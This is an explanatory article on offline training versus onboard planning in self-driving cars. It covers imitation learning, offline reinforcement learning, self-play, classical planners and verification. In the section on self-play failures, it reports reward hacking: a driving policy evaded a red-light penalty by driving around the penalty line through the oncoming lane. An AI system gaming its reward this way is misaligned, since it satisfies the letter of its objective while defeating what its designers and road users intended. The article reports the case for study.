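# Offline training and online computation in self-driving systems, and what each allows engineers to verify

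## When a driving decision is computed, and how its rule is obtained

A self-driving system uses sensors, computers and software to steer, accelerate and brake a car in place of a human driver. Many times a second, it turns sensor measurements into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. Engineers can do most of the work behind those commands before the trip or leave it to the car's computer during the trip.

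In offline training, the usual way to prepare a driving rule beforehand, engineers fit a model's numerical parameters to recorded or simulated driving, and the parameters then stay fixed while the car drives. In online computation, a program on the vehicle searches through possible motions, optimises one, or checks one for the current situation. Most current systems do some of each. The mix matters to anyone who has to show that the car is safe, because an argument that works for a page of braking rules may be useless for a network with millions of parameters.

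### One braking decision

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), 30 metres behind another car at the same speed, and the car in front begins to slow at 3 metres per second squared. If the following car does nothing, it hits the car in front about 4.5 seconds later. If it brakes equally hard after a one-second delay, it stops 10 metres behind the car in front, and after a 1.5-second delay it stops at that car's bumper.

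*A Survey of Motion Planning and Control Techniques for Self-driving Urban Vehicles* (Paden, Čáp et al., 2016) describes the steps a typical system runs through in that time. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) deliver raw measurements. Perception software turns them into a scene state, an explicit description of the road, the vehicle and other road users. Here, the scene state records that the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m behind a leader whose speed is 19.7 m/s and falling, with a van alongside in the left lane. A behavioural layer picks the local task, which is to stay in the lane and follow the leader, since the van rules out a lane change. A motion planner then plans the car's motion over the next few seconds. Finally, a feedback controller converts that plan into brake commands and corrects any difference between the car's actual and planned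 motion. The system also has a route planner above the behavioural layer, but it plays no part in the braking.

Some systems have no explicit scene state between the sensor data and the plan. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, define an end-to-end system as a fully differentiable program that takes raw sensor data and produces a plan or control commands. "Differentiable" means that training can trace an error in the final plan back through every stage and adjust all the stages together. Such a system may have separate stages with readable outputs, or it may be a single network in which no internal value clearly corresponds to "gap, 30 metres".

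### Policy, trajectory, cost and constraint

A policy is a function from the information available on the vehicle to what the vehicle does next:

u = π(x)

Here x is the input, either a scene state or the sensor data themselves, and u is the control: so much braking, so much steering. In the example x contains the two speeds and the gap, and u might be a deceleration of 3 m/s². (Paden and colleagues use the letter π for a trajectory, which can confuse anyone who reads their survey next to the literature on learning.)

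A trajectory is a planned sequence of positions and speeds over the next few seconds. A path specifies where the car goes but not when. This distinction matters for braking because a car that brakes and one that collides can follow the same path at different speeds. The planner is the part of the system that chooses the trajectory, by any method.

To choose, a planner generally needs some way of ranking trajectories and some way of ruling them out. A cost is a number that grows with whatever engineers want less of, such as harsh braking, lost time or closeness to other cars. A constraint is a condition that an acceptable trajectory must meet, for instance that the cars never overlap or that deceleration never exceeds what the tyres can deliver. Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, write the planning problem in a standard form, which in slightly simplified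 notation runs:

minimise J(x₁, u₁) + J(x₂, u₂) + … + F(xₙ)

subject to xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), with every xᵢ and uᵢ within its limits and every xᵢ in free space

J is the cost of each step, and F is the cost of the state where the plan ends. The function f is a model of motion that takes the current state and control and returns the state one step later. Free space is the set of states without a collision.

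A planner that solves this problem from scratch ten times a second is also a policy, because it returns the same u whenever it gets the same x, the same settings and enough time to finish. The equation u = π(x) therefore describes both trained networks and classical planners. It doesn't specify how engineers obtained π or how much work the car's computer does to evaluate it.

### Two questions, four combinations

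When a driving decision is computed is independent of how its rule is obtained. The decision can be computed beforehand or on the road, its rule can be learned or written by engineers, and all four combinations exist. People often confuse the two distinctions, assuming that learned rules produce decisions settled beforehand and that rules written by engineers produce decisions worked out on the road.

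| | Engineers wrote the rule | Training produced the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision settled before the drive** | Precomputed control table: the car looks up a stored command | Trained network: the car evaluates a fixed function |
| **Decision worked out during the drive** | Classical model predictive control: the car optimises a plan with a written model and cost | Search with a learned model or a learned cost |

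The trained network is the most familiar case today. Its rule lies in its parameters, which stay fixed after training. The car's computer only evaluates the network, though this can take a great deal of computation. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1988) described a small early steering network with 1,217 inputs, each connected to 29 intermediate units, which were each connected to 46 outputs. Those roughly 36,600 connections required about 36,600 multiplications for every camera image, whether the stretch of road was easy or hard. The program never proposed a turn, predicted the result and then tried another.

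Modern networks are vastly larger, but the same description holds for the plain ones. According to *A look under our trunk* (2026), from the robotaxi company Waymo, its system runs entirely on the vehicle and processes decisions within milliseconds, and its custom chips alone can perform more than 1,000 trillion operations a second. A heavy load on the car's computer therefore doesn't show that it is running a search.

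Engineers can also compute driving decisions in advance without any learning, by storing them in a table. For the braking example, they could write down a cost and a motion model, divide the gap into steps of one metre from 0 to 100 and each car's speed into steps of 1 m/s from 0 to 40, and solve the planning problem once for each combination. The table would hold about 170,000 decelerations, and on the road the computer would look up the nearest entry. Adding one more car, with its own gap and speed, would increase the table to roughly 700 million entries, which is why tables suit small, self-contained problems.

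A short written formula belongs in the same cell because it also compares no alternatives on the road. Boss, the robot car that won a 2007 race through a mock town, used one to follow traffic. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008) describes a rule meant to match the speed of the car ahead while correcting the gap in proportion to how far it was from the desired length. The desired gap was one vehicle length for every 10 miles per hour, with a fixed minimum. If Boss was going faster than the car ahead, it slowed at a single preset rate.

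Classical model predictive control (MPC) computes its decisions during the drive. The computer takes the current scene state, optimises a plan for the next few seconds using a written model of motion and a written objective function, carries out the first step, and then starts again from new measurements. In the braking example, it would compare a gentle early deceleration with a harder late one and keep whichever scores better on the objective within the constraints. Engineers settle the rule for finding the answer in advance, but not the answer for a particular 30-metre gap. In that sense, every cell of the table contains a decision someone made before the trip.

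In the remaining cell, the system searches while driving, and some of what the search relies on comes from training. Chen and colleagues describe one family in which a network learns a cost from human driving, and a simple algorithm with no learned parts then samples candidate trajectories and selects the one with the lowest cost. Training lowers the cost of the human driver's trajectory and raises the cost of the alternatives. In the *Predictive Planner for Autonomous Driving with Consistency Models* (2025), a generative network supplies the trajectories, and hand-written terms steer the sampling towards a goal and penalise acceleration and turning beyond set limits.

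Real systems can combine categories that the table separates. Boss stored a lookup table of approximate solutions, but used it only to give its online optimiser a good first guess. Fast route planners also combine offline and online computation, at a larger scale. Paden and colleagues report that, after processing the map once in advance, these planners find an optimal route across a continent in milliseconds. A trained planner that generates twenty trajectories and scores them is also doing a form of search, even if its makers describe it as a network.

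The two questions should be kept separate because they affect safety evidence differently. Whether engineers wrote the rule largely determines whether they can read it, and when the decision is computed determines how long they have to examine it. An analyst can spend a week on the 170,000 entries of the braking table, or on a trained network that is just as fixed but much harder to read. A plan computed on the road can get only the checks that fit into a fraction of a second, unless someone has proved something in advance about the procedure that generates it.

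### Testing, verification and validation

"Offline" also describes testing, which causes some confusion. Offline training changes a model's parameters, while offline testing measures how the unchanged system performs, on recordings or in a simulator, before it goes on the road. The same tools often serve both purposes. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), for example, lists training and testing together as uses of the company's simulator. Engineers then have to keep some scenarios out of training, because otherwise a good score may only show that the model was trained on the test scenarios. A classical planner with no trained parts needs offline testing as much as a network does.

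Verification means showing that a system meets a stated specification, by proof, exhaustive analysis or testing. Validation means showing that the specified system is safe and suitable in real use. Pezze and Young, who write about software testing in general, add that validation compares people's actual needs with the specification as well as with the finished product. Take the requirement "if the car in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s², stay at least two metres behind it". Engineers could fully verify a system against this requirement and still have an unsafe car, because a car in front that hits a stationary lorry decelerates at far more than 8 m/s². Finding that gap in the requirement is validation. Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues use the term more broadly in their 2026 textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, applying it to the whole range of methods, including formal ones that others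 would call verification.

Inspecting a system means reading its rule or reading what it computed on a particular occasion. After a late stop, for example, an engineer might find in the log that the scene state placed the car ahead at 45 metres when the true gap was 30, and conclude that the fault was in perception rather than the planner. This explains one decision and shows the engineer where to make a repair, but it gives no assurance about the next decision.

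A proof establishes a claim for every case in a stated set, including cases nobody has tried. For example, a proof might show that a planner's commands keep two cars apart for all gaps above some distance and all speeds below some limit. The guarantee depends on the proof's assumptions, so a proof that assumes the measured gap is exact gives little assurance when the measurement is off by 15 metres.

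Testing means running the system on particular cases and recording what happens. A single collision shows that the system can fail under the conditions of the test. A thousand uneventful runs support an estimate of how often it fails, but only in similar driving, and the hard part is usually establishing that the driving is similar.

### From ALVINN to the systems of 2026

In 1988 Pomerleau trained the ALVINN network on 1,200 computer-generated road images and used it to steer a converted van along 400 metres of wooded path at half a metre per second. Colleagues at Carnegie Mellon had driven the same course at twice that speed with conventional image processing, on a faster computer. But their kind of system had taken many months to develop, and ALVINN's training took half an hour. ALVINN could only steer, and Pomerleau listed stopping for obstacles as a possible extension. His *Efficient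 Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a later version that learned from a human's driving in under five minutes.

For the next two decades, engineers nonetheless relied mostly on written rules and online search. In 2004 the American defence research agency DARPA held a 150-mile desert race for driverless vehicles, and none of the 15 entrants finished. Five of 23 teams finished a similar course in 2005. Six teams completed the 2007 Urban Challenge, which added traffic and intersections. Paden and colleagues note that most teams in that event chose behaviours with finite state machines, which are written lists of situations and the conditions for switching between them. Boss, the winner, generated candidate trajectories on the road and scored each for obstacles, smoothness and distance from the lane centre. Neural driving returned in the 2010s, once graphics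 processors made large networks practical. Chen and colleagues date a marked jump in performance to 2021, when researchers brought in transformers, the network design behind large language models.

By December 2025 the leading companies had largely converged on trained planners. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla had replaced its older modular code with an end-to-end design a couple of years earlier, and that the British start-up Wayve trained a single model for the whole driving task. Waymo was known for hand-written rules but also ran a network trained end to end, though the network had several distinct parts. In August 2026 Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* argued for fewer and larger models, alongside a separate onboard layer that checks each proposed trajectory and a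 slower reasoning model for unusual scenes.

Other mixtures of learning and optimisation remain in use. Hu and colleagues report that learning-based methods mostly handle the upper levels, such as choosing a manoeuvre, with conventional optimisation underneath as a safety layer. This description fits the research literature better than it fits Waymo, whose trained model generates the trajectory itself. *Lab2Car* (2024), a research example of the layered arrangement, takes plans from experimental planners, including a network that imitates human drivers, and passes them through MPC before the car moves.

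The amount of training used to produce a driving network varies widely. Nvidia trained its Alpamayo 1 driving model on 80,000 hours of selected driving data. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (November 2026) describes a much smaller camera-only policy that trains in under a day on one machine with eight graphics processors. This policy outscored Alpamayo 1 in Nvidia's AlpaSim simulator.

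## How a driving policy is trained before the drive

KE:SAI trained its one-day policy only by having it copy human drivers. Engineers can also train a policy on a fixed log of good and bad driving with a score for each step, or let it practise in a simulator. In each case, a training program adjusts a network's parameters until the engineers stop it and load the result onto the car. The methods differ in where the examples come from and what counts as an improvement, and those differences largely determine how the finished policy fails.

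### Imitation learning

Imitation learning uses recordings of an expert driver, cut into pairs of the vehicle's information at a given moment, xᵢ, and the expert's action, uᵢ. The expert can be a person or a program. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, recorded 80 hours of driving by an automated expert in CARLA, an open driving simulator that gave the expert the exact position of every car and pedestrian. The networks they trained received only a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn left at the next intersection". The command was needed because an image doesn't show which way the passenger wants to go.

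Training looks for parameters θ that bring the policy's outputs close to the expert's:

minimise over θ: ℓ(π(x₁; θ), u₁) + ℓ(π(x₂; θ), u₂) + …

The loss ℓ is often the squared difference. If the human in the braking example slowed at 3 m/s² and the network's output is 2 m/s², the loss for that moment is 1. The training program takes a small batch of moments, works out how the average loss would change with each parameter, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Codevilla and colleagues used batches of 120 images and up to 500,000 updates. After training, engineers install only the network in the car, without the recordings or the loss.

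Training a policy to minimize squared error causes problems wherever more than one action is right. If half the recorded drivers take the left branch of a fork and half take the right, the output with the lowest squared error runs between the two. KE:SAI's policy avoids this with a generative planner, which can represent both branches during training and produce a path along one of them on the road.

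### How small errors compound

The imitation loss covers only the situations that the expert reached. Once the network is driving, its own outputs determine which situations come next. If it steers slightly wide on a bend, the car ends up closer to the edge of the lane than any recorded driver was. The camera image then differs a little from those in the training data, and the next output is likely to be worse. The model's own driving has caused distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the model encounters.

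Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get, starting from an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell. Let T be the number of decisions in a drive, and let each step cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let ε be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert reaches. Then

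total cost of the policy ≤ total cost of the expert + εT²

The factor of T² arises because the first mistake can come at any of T steps and can spoil every step that follows.

The growth is only linear if the error stays at ε in the situations that the policy itself reaches:

total cost of the policy ≤ total cost of the expert + kεT

Here k (u in Ross and colleagues' notation) is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It is small when the expert can bring the car back to the middle of the lane within a few steps. If the wrong action puts the car in a ditch, k can be as large as T, and the advantage over the quadratic bound disappears.

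If ε = 0.001 and T = 100 (ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second), the first bound allows an extra cost of εT² = 10, equivalent to ten failed steps out of a hundred. The second bound, with k = 1, allows an extra cost of εT = 0.1.

These are upper limits rather than predictions. A policy with ε = 0.001 might add no cost if its departures from the expert are harmless. If every departure were irrecoverable and each later step cost 1, the expected extra cost would be about 5. The quadratic bound stops being informative at 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds, where it allows an extra cost of 1,000, the most any policy could incur. The bound explains why imitation can fail, but engineers could not use it to certify a car.

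To get the linear growth, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. In the first round the expert drives, and engineers train a policy on the recording. In each later round the latest policy drives, and the expert labels every situation it reached with the action the expert would have taken. Engineers add these labels to all the earlier data and train again. After the last round they keep whichever policy does best on validation data. (The "online learning" of the title refers to data that arrive in rounds. All of this happens before the car goes into service.)

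DAgger's guarantee requires a number of rounds that grows roughly with kT, and its bound includes an added constant. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point. A deep network's training loss isn't convex in the parameters, so DAgger is a sensible procedure for modern driving models, but the proof doesn't directly apply to them. DAgger also needs an expert who can say what to do in situations the expert didn't create. Unlike a person, a program with access to the simulator's full state can do this millions of times.

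Engineers have substitutes that take less work. Codevilla and colleagues disturbed the expert's driving in 10% of their data so that the recordings would include the expert's recoveries. They also added two side cameras angled at 30 degrees, which showed the road roughly as it would look from a car pointed off course.

### Copying the past instead of reading the road

Recordings also contain misleading patterns. Most driving is uneventful, so the current speed closely predicts the speed a second later, and a network can lower its loss a lot by repeating what the car is already doing. Researchers call this the copycat problem. In the braking example, such a policy would hold 20 m/s for a while after the car in front began to slow, and a 1.5-second delay was enough to close the gap completely.

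KE:SAI found a second shortcut in the target points, which mark the intended route 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead. A policy trained with them from the start tends to steer toward the points even when one lies off the road. To prevent both shortcuts, the network first learns perception alone, without the speed or the target points, then driving with the speed but no target points, and finally driving with target points. Even in the last stage, the training program drops each point 91% of the time, which leaves about three-quarters of the examples with none.

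Changing the order of training doesn't remove every misleading cue. *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Noguchi and Yamamoto, 2025) describes a policy that brakes because the car ahead shows brake lights, when the real reason to brake is an obstacle further on. That policy would match the recordings almost perfectly but fail to brake for an obstacle when there was no car ahead.

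### Why error on recordings predicts driving poorly

The imitation loss is an open-loop measure because it compares the policy's outputs with a recording that those outputs can't change. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions affect what happens next, as they do on the road. Open-loop tests are cheap and safe, so it matters whether a low open-loop loss predicts good closed-loop driving.

Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 networks with different amounts of data, designs and training settings. They measured each network's steering error on recordings, then had it drive 25 trips in CARLA. The networks only steered, while the expert supplied throttle and brake. In an unfamiliar town and weather, the correlation between squared steering error and the share of trips completed was only 0.39 in magnitude among the half of the models with the lowest steering error. It rose to 0.77 when the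 recordings included the side cameras, which fits the account of compounding errors, since the side views test the policy away from the expert's path.

In one comparison, a network trained on 5 hours of driving had a lower steering error in the familiar town than one trained on 25 hours (0.0005 against 0.0007), but it completed 60% of its trips, compared with 76% for the other. In another pair with similar errors, one model completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one. It typically crashed because it mistimed a turn, and a mistake that lasts a second has little effect on an error averaged over hours of recordings.

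That experiment is old, and its towns were simple. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) repeated it with 82 variants of a stronger imitation model on 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 km. They compared open-loop measures with CARLA's Driving Score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. Two measures that had done comparatively well in 2018 correlated with Driving Score at 0.22 and 0.56. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation between models.

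Aich and colleagues' measure gives more weight to errors in situations where the model is unsure. To find those situations, they run the network several times with random parts switched off and see how much its outputs vary. Weighting the errors raised the correlation to 0.69, and to 0.80 when they used several separately trained networks. They also tuned the weights inside their measure, which probably makes it look slightly better than it is. On a radio-controlled car in a pedestrian plaza, the unweighted error in steering and throttle tracked the Driving Score better than the weighted version.

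Even a correlation of 0.69 leaves more than half the variation unexplained. Engineers can use such a measure to discard weak candidates, but it can't show that the remaining ones drive safely, partly because distance from the recorded action doesn't reflect how dangerous an error is. Moving half a lane to the left of the recorded path gives the same error as moving half a lane to the right, even if there is a lorry on one side and an empty lane on the other.

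This is why the most persuasive results for imitation come from closed-loop tests, in which the policy itself drives. KE:SAI's network has 68 million parameters and was trained on about 1,800 hours of public recordings. With one set of weights, it roughly matched the best published policy on each of six benchmarks, among policies trained only by imitation and without closed-loop fine-tuning. It also beat Alpamayo 1 and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, in closed-loop tests in AlpaSim. About seven of the 1,800 hours came from AlpaSim's own training scenes, so the simulator was not entirely unfamiliar. The data, code and weights are public, along with a log of more than 50 experiments, including the failures, so anyone with the hardware can check the result. Nobody outside Nvidia can do the same for Alpamayo 1, because the company released the weights but not the training data or recipe.

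### Offline reinforcement learning

Imitation has no notion of a bad outcome. A collision and a slightly wide turn are both just departures from the recording. Reinforcement learning replaces the expert's action with a reward r at each step, which is a cost with the sign reversed: positive for progress, say, and heavily negative for a crash. The objective is the expected return,

maximise over θ: E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

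where E is an average over the ways the drive might unfold, and the discount γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a crash five seconds away counts for about 60% of a crash now.

In offline reinforcement learning, the policy never drives during training. It learns from a fixed set of records, each holding a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. Records of bad driving are useful for this training. Noguchi and Yamamoto of Toyota built their set in a simulator that generates realistic camera images from real recordings. They ran imitation policies with noise added to their plans, and a policy that chose at random. The resulting log contained successful drives, collisions and departures from the route.

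They then trained two networks together, a critic and an actor. The critic estimates Q(x, u), the expected return from taking action u in state x and following the policy from then on. Each update moves that estimate towards the recorded reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, r + γQ(x′, u′). The actor is the policy, and it is the only network that has to be installed on the car. Each update makes the actor more likely to choose actions with above-average Q estimates.

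The critic's estimates are least reliable for actions that the log doesn't contain. Suppose the log includes many examples of braking behind a slowing car but none of swerving into the next lane at full speed. The critic still estimates the value of the swerve by extrapolating, and some such estimates will be far too high. Because the actor is updated towards actions with high estimates, the policy learns to choose the overestimated ones, and the errors also inflate the estimates for earlier states. In a simulator, the policy would soon try the swerve and crash, which would lower the estimate, but a policy trained only on a fixed log never tries it, so the error isn't corrected.

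Researchers deal with this either by keeping the policy close to actions in the data or by making the critic pessimistic about actions outside it. Noguchi and Yamamoto chose the first approach, but staying close to their log would have meant copying its collisions. So for each state they took the two nearest points on the original human drive, interpolated between the human trajectories there, and pulled the actor towards the result. They report fewer collisions and more completed routes than with imitation alone. However, training and testing used the same image generator, so these improvements show little about how the policy would perform with a real camera.

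### Practice in simulation

When simulating driving takes little enough compute, engineers can train the policy without the fixed log. The policy drives in the simulator, a critic estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected, and the update makes the better actions more likely and the worse ones less likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for this, also limits how far one batch of experience can shift the policy. The updated policy then drives again, so the data always come from situations it reaches itself. This removes the mismatch behind the εT² bound, at least inside the simulator.

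In self-play, copies of the policy being trained control the other road users. *TerraZero* (2026) describes the result as an automatic curriculum, because the traffic becomes more competent as the policy does.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), from Apple, is the largest demonstration for driving. Its simulator, GIGAFLOW, puts up to 150 road users at a time on randomly distorted versions of eight synthetic maps. Simulated drivers are rewarded for reaching destinations and staying aligned with the lane, and penalised for collisions, harsh manoeuvres and running red lights or stop signs. Each driver gets its own random weighting of these terms as an input, so one network of six million parameters produces cautious drivers, reckless ones and a few that drive against traffic.

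A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the quoted cost of less than $5 per million km, the run costs under $8,000. Most of this driving is uneventful, and the training program discards up to 80% of it, keeping the moments when an action was clearly better or worse than the critic predicted.

The policy was trained without any human driving data, yet it beat the best earlier specialist policy on each of three benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax. The last two replay situations recorded on real roads. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed the policy's collisions one by one. It had 187 in 44,097 Waymax scenarios, and they judged five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. Most of the others involved simulated cars that swerved into it or scenarios that began with vehicles already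 overlapping. The developers classified the collisions themselves, but they published videos of every case.

When the researchers blocked the policy's route 156 metres ahead, it took a different one without any search during the drive. The network contains no planning module that compares routes, and training had already shaped its response to such a scene. This is about as far as anyone has taken the idea of settling driving decisions beforehand.

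The policy's most quoted result is an average of over 3 million km between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare this with about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers, but the two numbers measure different things. In the 3-million-km test, every other driver was a copy of the same policy, with its settings adjusted towards safety, and the researchers had reduced the random disturbances used in training. The test shows that the policy is very reliable among copies of itself. The benchmark results are better evidence about mixed traffic, but most of the nuPlan and Waymax scenarios last only 8 to 14 seconds.

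GIGAFLOW's policy also needs more supporting software and configuration than an end-to-end network does. It takes a scene state as input, so a car would need separate perception software to supply one. Engineers would also have to choose fixed values for the driving-style inputs, which affect how the policy drives. For example, lowering the weight on red lights makes the same network more likely to run them.

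### When the reward or the simulator is wrong

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) of the University of Tartu in Estonia describe their attempt to build a similar system for their own city. They trained it on a detailed map with 436 km of lanes. Their best-scoring model on one set of CARLA routes got a Driving Score of 30, against 93 for GIGAFLOW. This is weak evidence against self-play itself, because their networks were a tenth of the size and trained on far less driving, with 57 years' worth for the one they studied most closely. The paper is valuable mainly for its careful examination of the failures.

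The researchers had represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, but not across the oncoming lane, and penalised the car for crossing it. In 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected, the car avoided the penalty by using the oncoming lane to drive around the line and through the junction. Engineers call this reward hacking, because the policy did well by the reward as written but not as intended. Most of the other violations arose from a difference in definitions, since CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light changes.

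Driving policies mostly did not learn rules that were missing from the reward. Sisask and colleagues gave no penalty for ignoring the lines that mark who must give way. In 63 constructed encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road, the cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time. Hiding the lines changed the outcome in only one case. The two cars, driven by copies of the same policy, had learned to share the junction in a way unrelated to the traffic code.

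Such a convention is safe among copies of the same policy, but a human driver on the side road would expect to wait, and one on the main road would expect to go first. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, identify this mismatch as a key limitation of pure self-play and add a small amount of human driving data to the training. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a large model of human driving to supply an extra reward for human-like behaviour. Both methods need recordings of human driving, although self-play was attractive because it needed none.

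The simulator is another source of error. The Tartu policies made no real progress in CARLA until the team varied how strongly each simulated car responded to steering and acceleration, even though the policies were only moving from one simulator to another. Their training also assumed perfect knowledge of every nearby vehicle, which no real sensor provides. GIGAFLOW did include noise and hidden road users, but its developers say explicitly that they have not yet shown anything about physical cars.

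### Do rare events defeat training?

All these methods improve with more experience. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, have argued for a decade that the methods will improve too slowly where it matters most. In their 2016 paper, *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, they constructed cases in which end-to-end training needs exponentially more examples than training a system divided into meaningful parts.

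Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024), in *Autonomous decisions*, imagine a system with 1,000 distinct faults, each of which causes a failure once in a billion hours. Together they cause one failure per million hours. To reach one per ten million hours, engineers must fix 900 of them. A million cars driving an hour a day would reveal one failure a day, and the essay concludes that the work would take around three years. On the essay's own assumptions, it would take more than six, because each repair makes the next new fault slower to appear.

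Their latest version concerns the training process itself. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, consider an event that makes up a fraction p of the training examples. Over T updates, the event pushes the relevant parameters in the right direction about pT times. Meanwhile the common examples push them about at random, because ordinary driving usually allows several correct actions and the recording shows just one. Random pushes partly cancel, so their total grows only as √(T/d), where d is the dimension of the input. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

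pT / √(T/d) = p√(Td)

and for this to reach a fixed level, T must grow as 1/p². An event 100 times rarer needs 10,000 times as many updates, where simply waiting to see it equally often would take 100 times as many.

They then suppose that scenario frequencies follow a power law, where the i-th most common scenario occurs with frequency proportional to i^(−β). The error then falls as T^(−(β−1)/(2β)). Cutting the error tenfold takes 10,000 times as much data if β = 2, and ten billion times as much if β = 1.25. With β = 1.25, the exponent is 0.1 in magnitude, close to the one they quote for language models, but they don't measure β for driving in either of their 2026 essays.

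The derivation holds for a deliberately simple network with one hidden layer. Nine-tenths of its examples are of a single common type whose label is random, with two equally likely values, and the correct answers for the rare examples can be arbitrary. The result depends heavily on this last assumption, which means that learning one rare case doesn't help with another. Real driving is presumably easier, because a network that brakes for pedestrians has learned at least something that helps with a pedestrian carrying a mattress. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deep networks would do worse than their simple one, but they don't prove it.

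Researchers who scale up simulation in effect give a more direct reply, though they aren't answering Mobileye. Engineers can choose p, the event's share of the training data. Raising it from one in a million to one in ten thousand cuts the required number of updates by a factor of 10,000. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) argues that the range of situations in self-play grows directly with computing power, whereas recorded driving is expensive to extend. It reports that policies that drive from camera images improve steadily with more simulated experience, and that they transfer to real-world images after light adaptation of the perception part. *SimScale* (2025) builds simulated scenes from real recordings for the same purpose, but acknowledges that the fidelity of the simulation and the cost of running it still limit self-play with realistic sensors. GIGAFLOW addresses the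 noise differently, by discarding uninformative moments.

In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) of Mobileye agree that searching fleet recordings for rare events and simulating more of them both strengthen the training signal, and they say outright that end-to-end learning can still work. Their argument against simply collecting more of the same data is convincing, even if the exact exponents aren't. They add that average loss is a poor guide to safety in any case. A system that fails every time it meets a fallen motorcyclist may have a very low average loss, because fallen motorcyclists are rare.

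Their proposed remedy is Meteor, an in-house AI agent that looks for a pattern in a model's failures, names it, gathers or generates more examples and feeds them back into training. The essay gives no figures for how much this improves driving, and Mobileye has a commercial interest in the diagnosis. But Meteor does address a problem that computing power alone doesn't, because self-play can multiply encounters only between the kinds of road user that a simulator contains. Mobileye's examples from real footage include an aeroplane on the road, and a person or program must notice that such a case exists before anyone can raise its p.

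## How a classical planner computes a decision during the drive

If perception software reports an object in the lane, a classical planner calculates which motions would hit it. The calculation is the same for a motorcyclist, a mattress or an aeroplane, so the planner can brake for a fallen motorcyclist without needing recordings of one. The car's computer has to repeat this work many times a second, which leaves time to examine only a tiny share of the possible motions, and classical planners differ mainly in how they choose that share.

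### One planning cycle

PDM-Closed (PDM stands for Predictive Driver Model) is a planner with no trained parts, simple enough to follow through a whole cycle. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues designed it for nuPlan, a simulator that recreates recorded traffic (*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, 2023).

Each cycle starts from the scene state. A graph search over the map finds a sequence of lanes along the route, and the planner takes their centreline as its path. It then predicts the motion of other road users by assuming each will keep its current speed and direction for eight seconds.

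Next, PDM-Closed generates 15 candidate trajectories. They aim for five different speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, and for each speed there is one candidate on the centreline, one a metre to its left and one a metre to its right. The acceleration along each candidate comes from the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a car-following formula published in 2000:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

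Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s\* a safety margin, while a and δ are constants that engineers set. On an empty road the car accelerates at nearly a until it approaches the target speed. With a = 1 m/s² and a gap of half the safety margin, the last term equals 4, and the formula gives a deceleration between 3 and 4 m/s².

The planner simulates four seconds of each candidate, including the small errors the feedback controller will make in following it. It then scores the results on compliance with traffic rules, progress and comfort. PDM-Closed applies its constraints by giving a score of zero to any candidate that collides with a predicted position, leaves the road or makes no progress. The planner chooses the highest-scoring candidate, but replaces it with an emergency stop if it would collide within two seconds. The car carries out the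 start of the plan, and a tenth of a second later the cycle begins again with new measurements.

This repetition makes up for a crude forecast. In the braking example, the leader has just begun to slow and is travelling at 19.7 m/s, 30 metres ahead of a car at 20 m/s. If both speeds stayed constant, the gap after four seconds would be 28.8 metres. But the leader is slowing at 3 m/s², so the gap would be less than 5 metres if the following car kept its speed. One second later, the leader's measured speed is 16.7 m/s, and the same constant-speed forecast puts the gap at 15 metres after another four seconds. That forecast is still too long, but it is short enough to make the planner favour slower candidates. When Dauner and colleagues removed the forecasts, the planner's score in simulated traffic fell from 92 out of 100 to 86.

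### Too many plans to try

Fifteen candidates is a very small number. Suppose a planner instead chose among 15 actions (five accelerations combined with three steering angles) every half second for five seconds. Those ten choices give 15¹⁰, or about 5.8 × 10¹¹, possible sequences. Checking them all at one microsecond each would take nearly a week, but the car has perhaps 100 milliseconds to decide.

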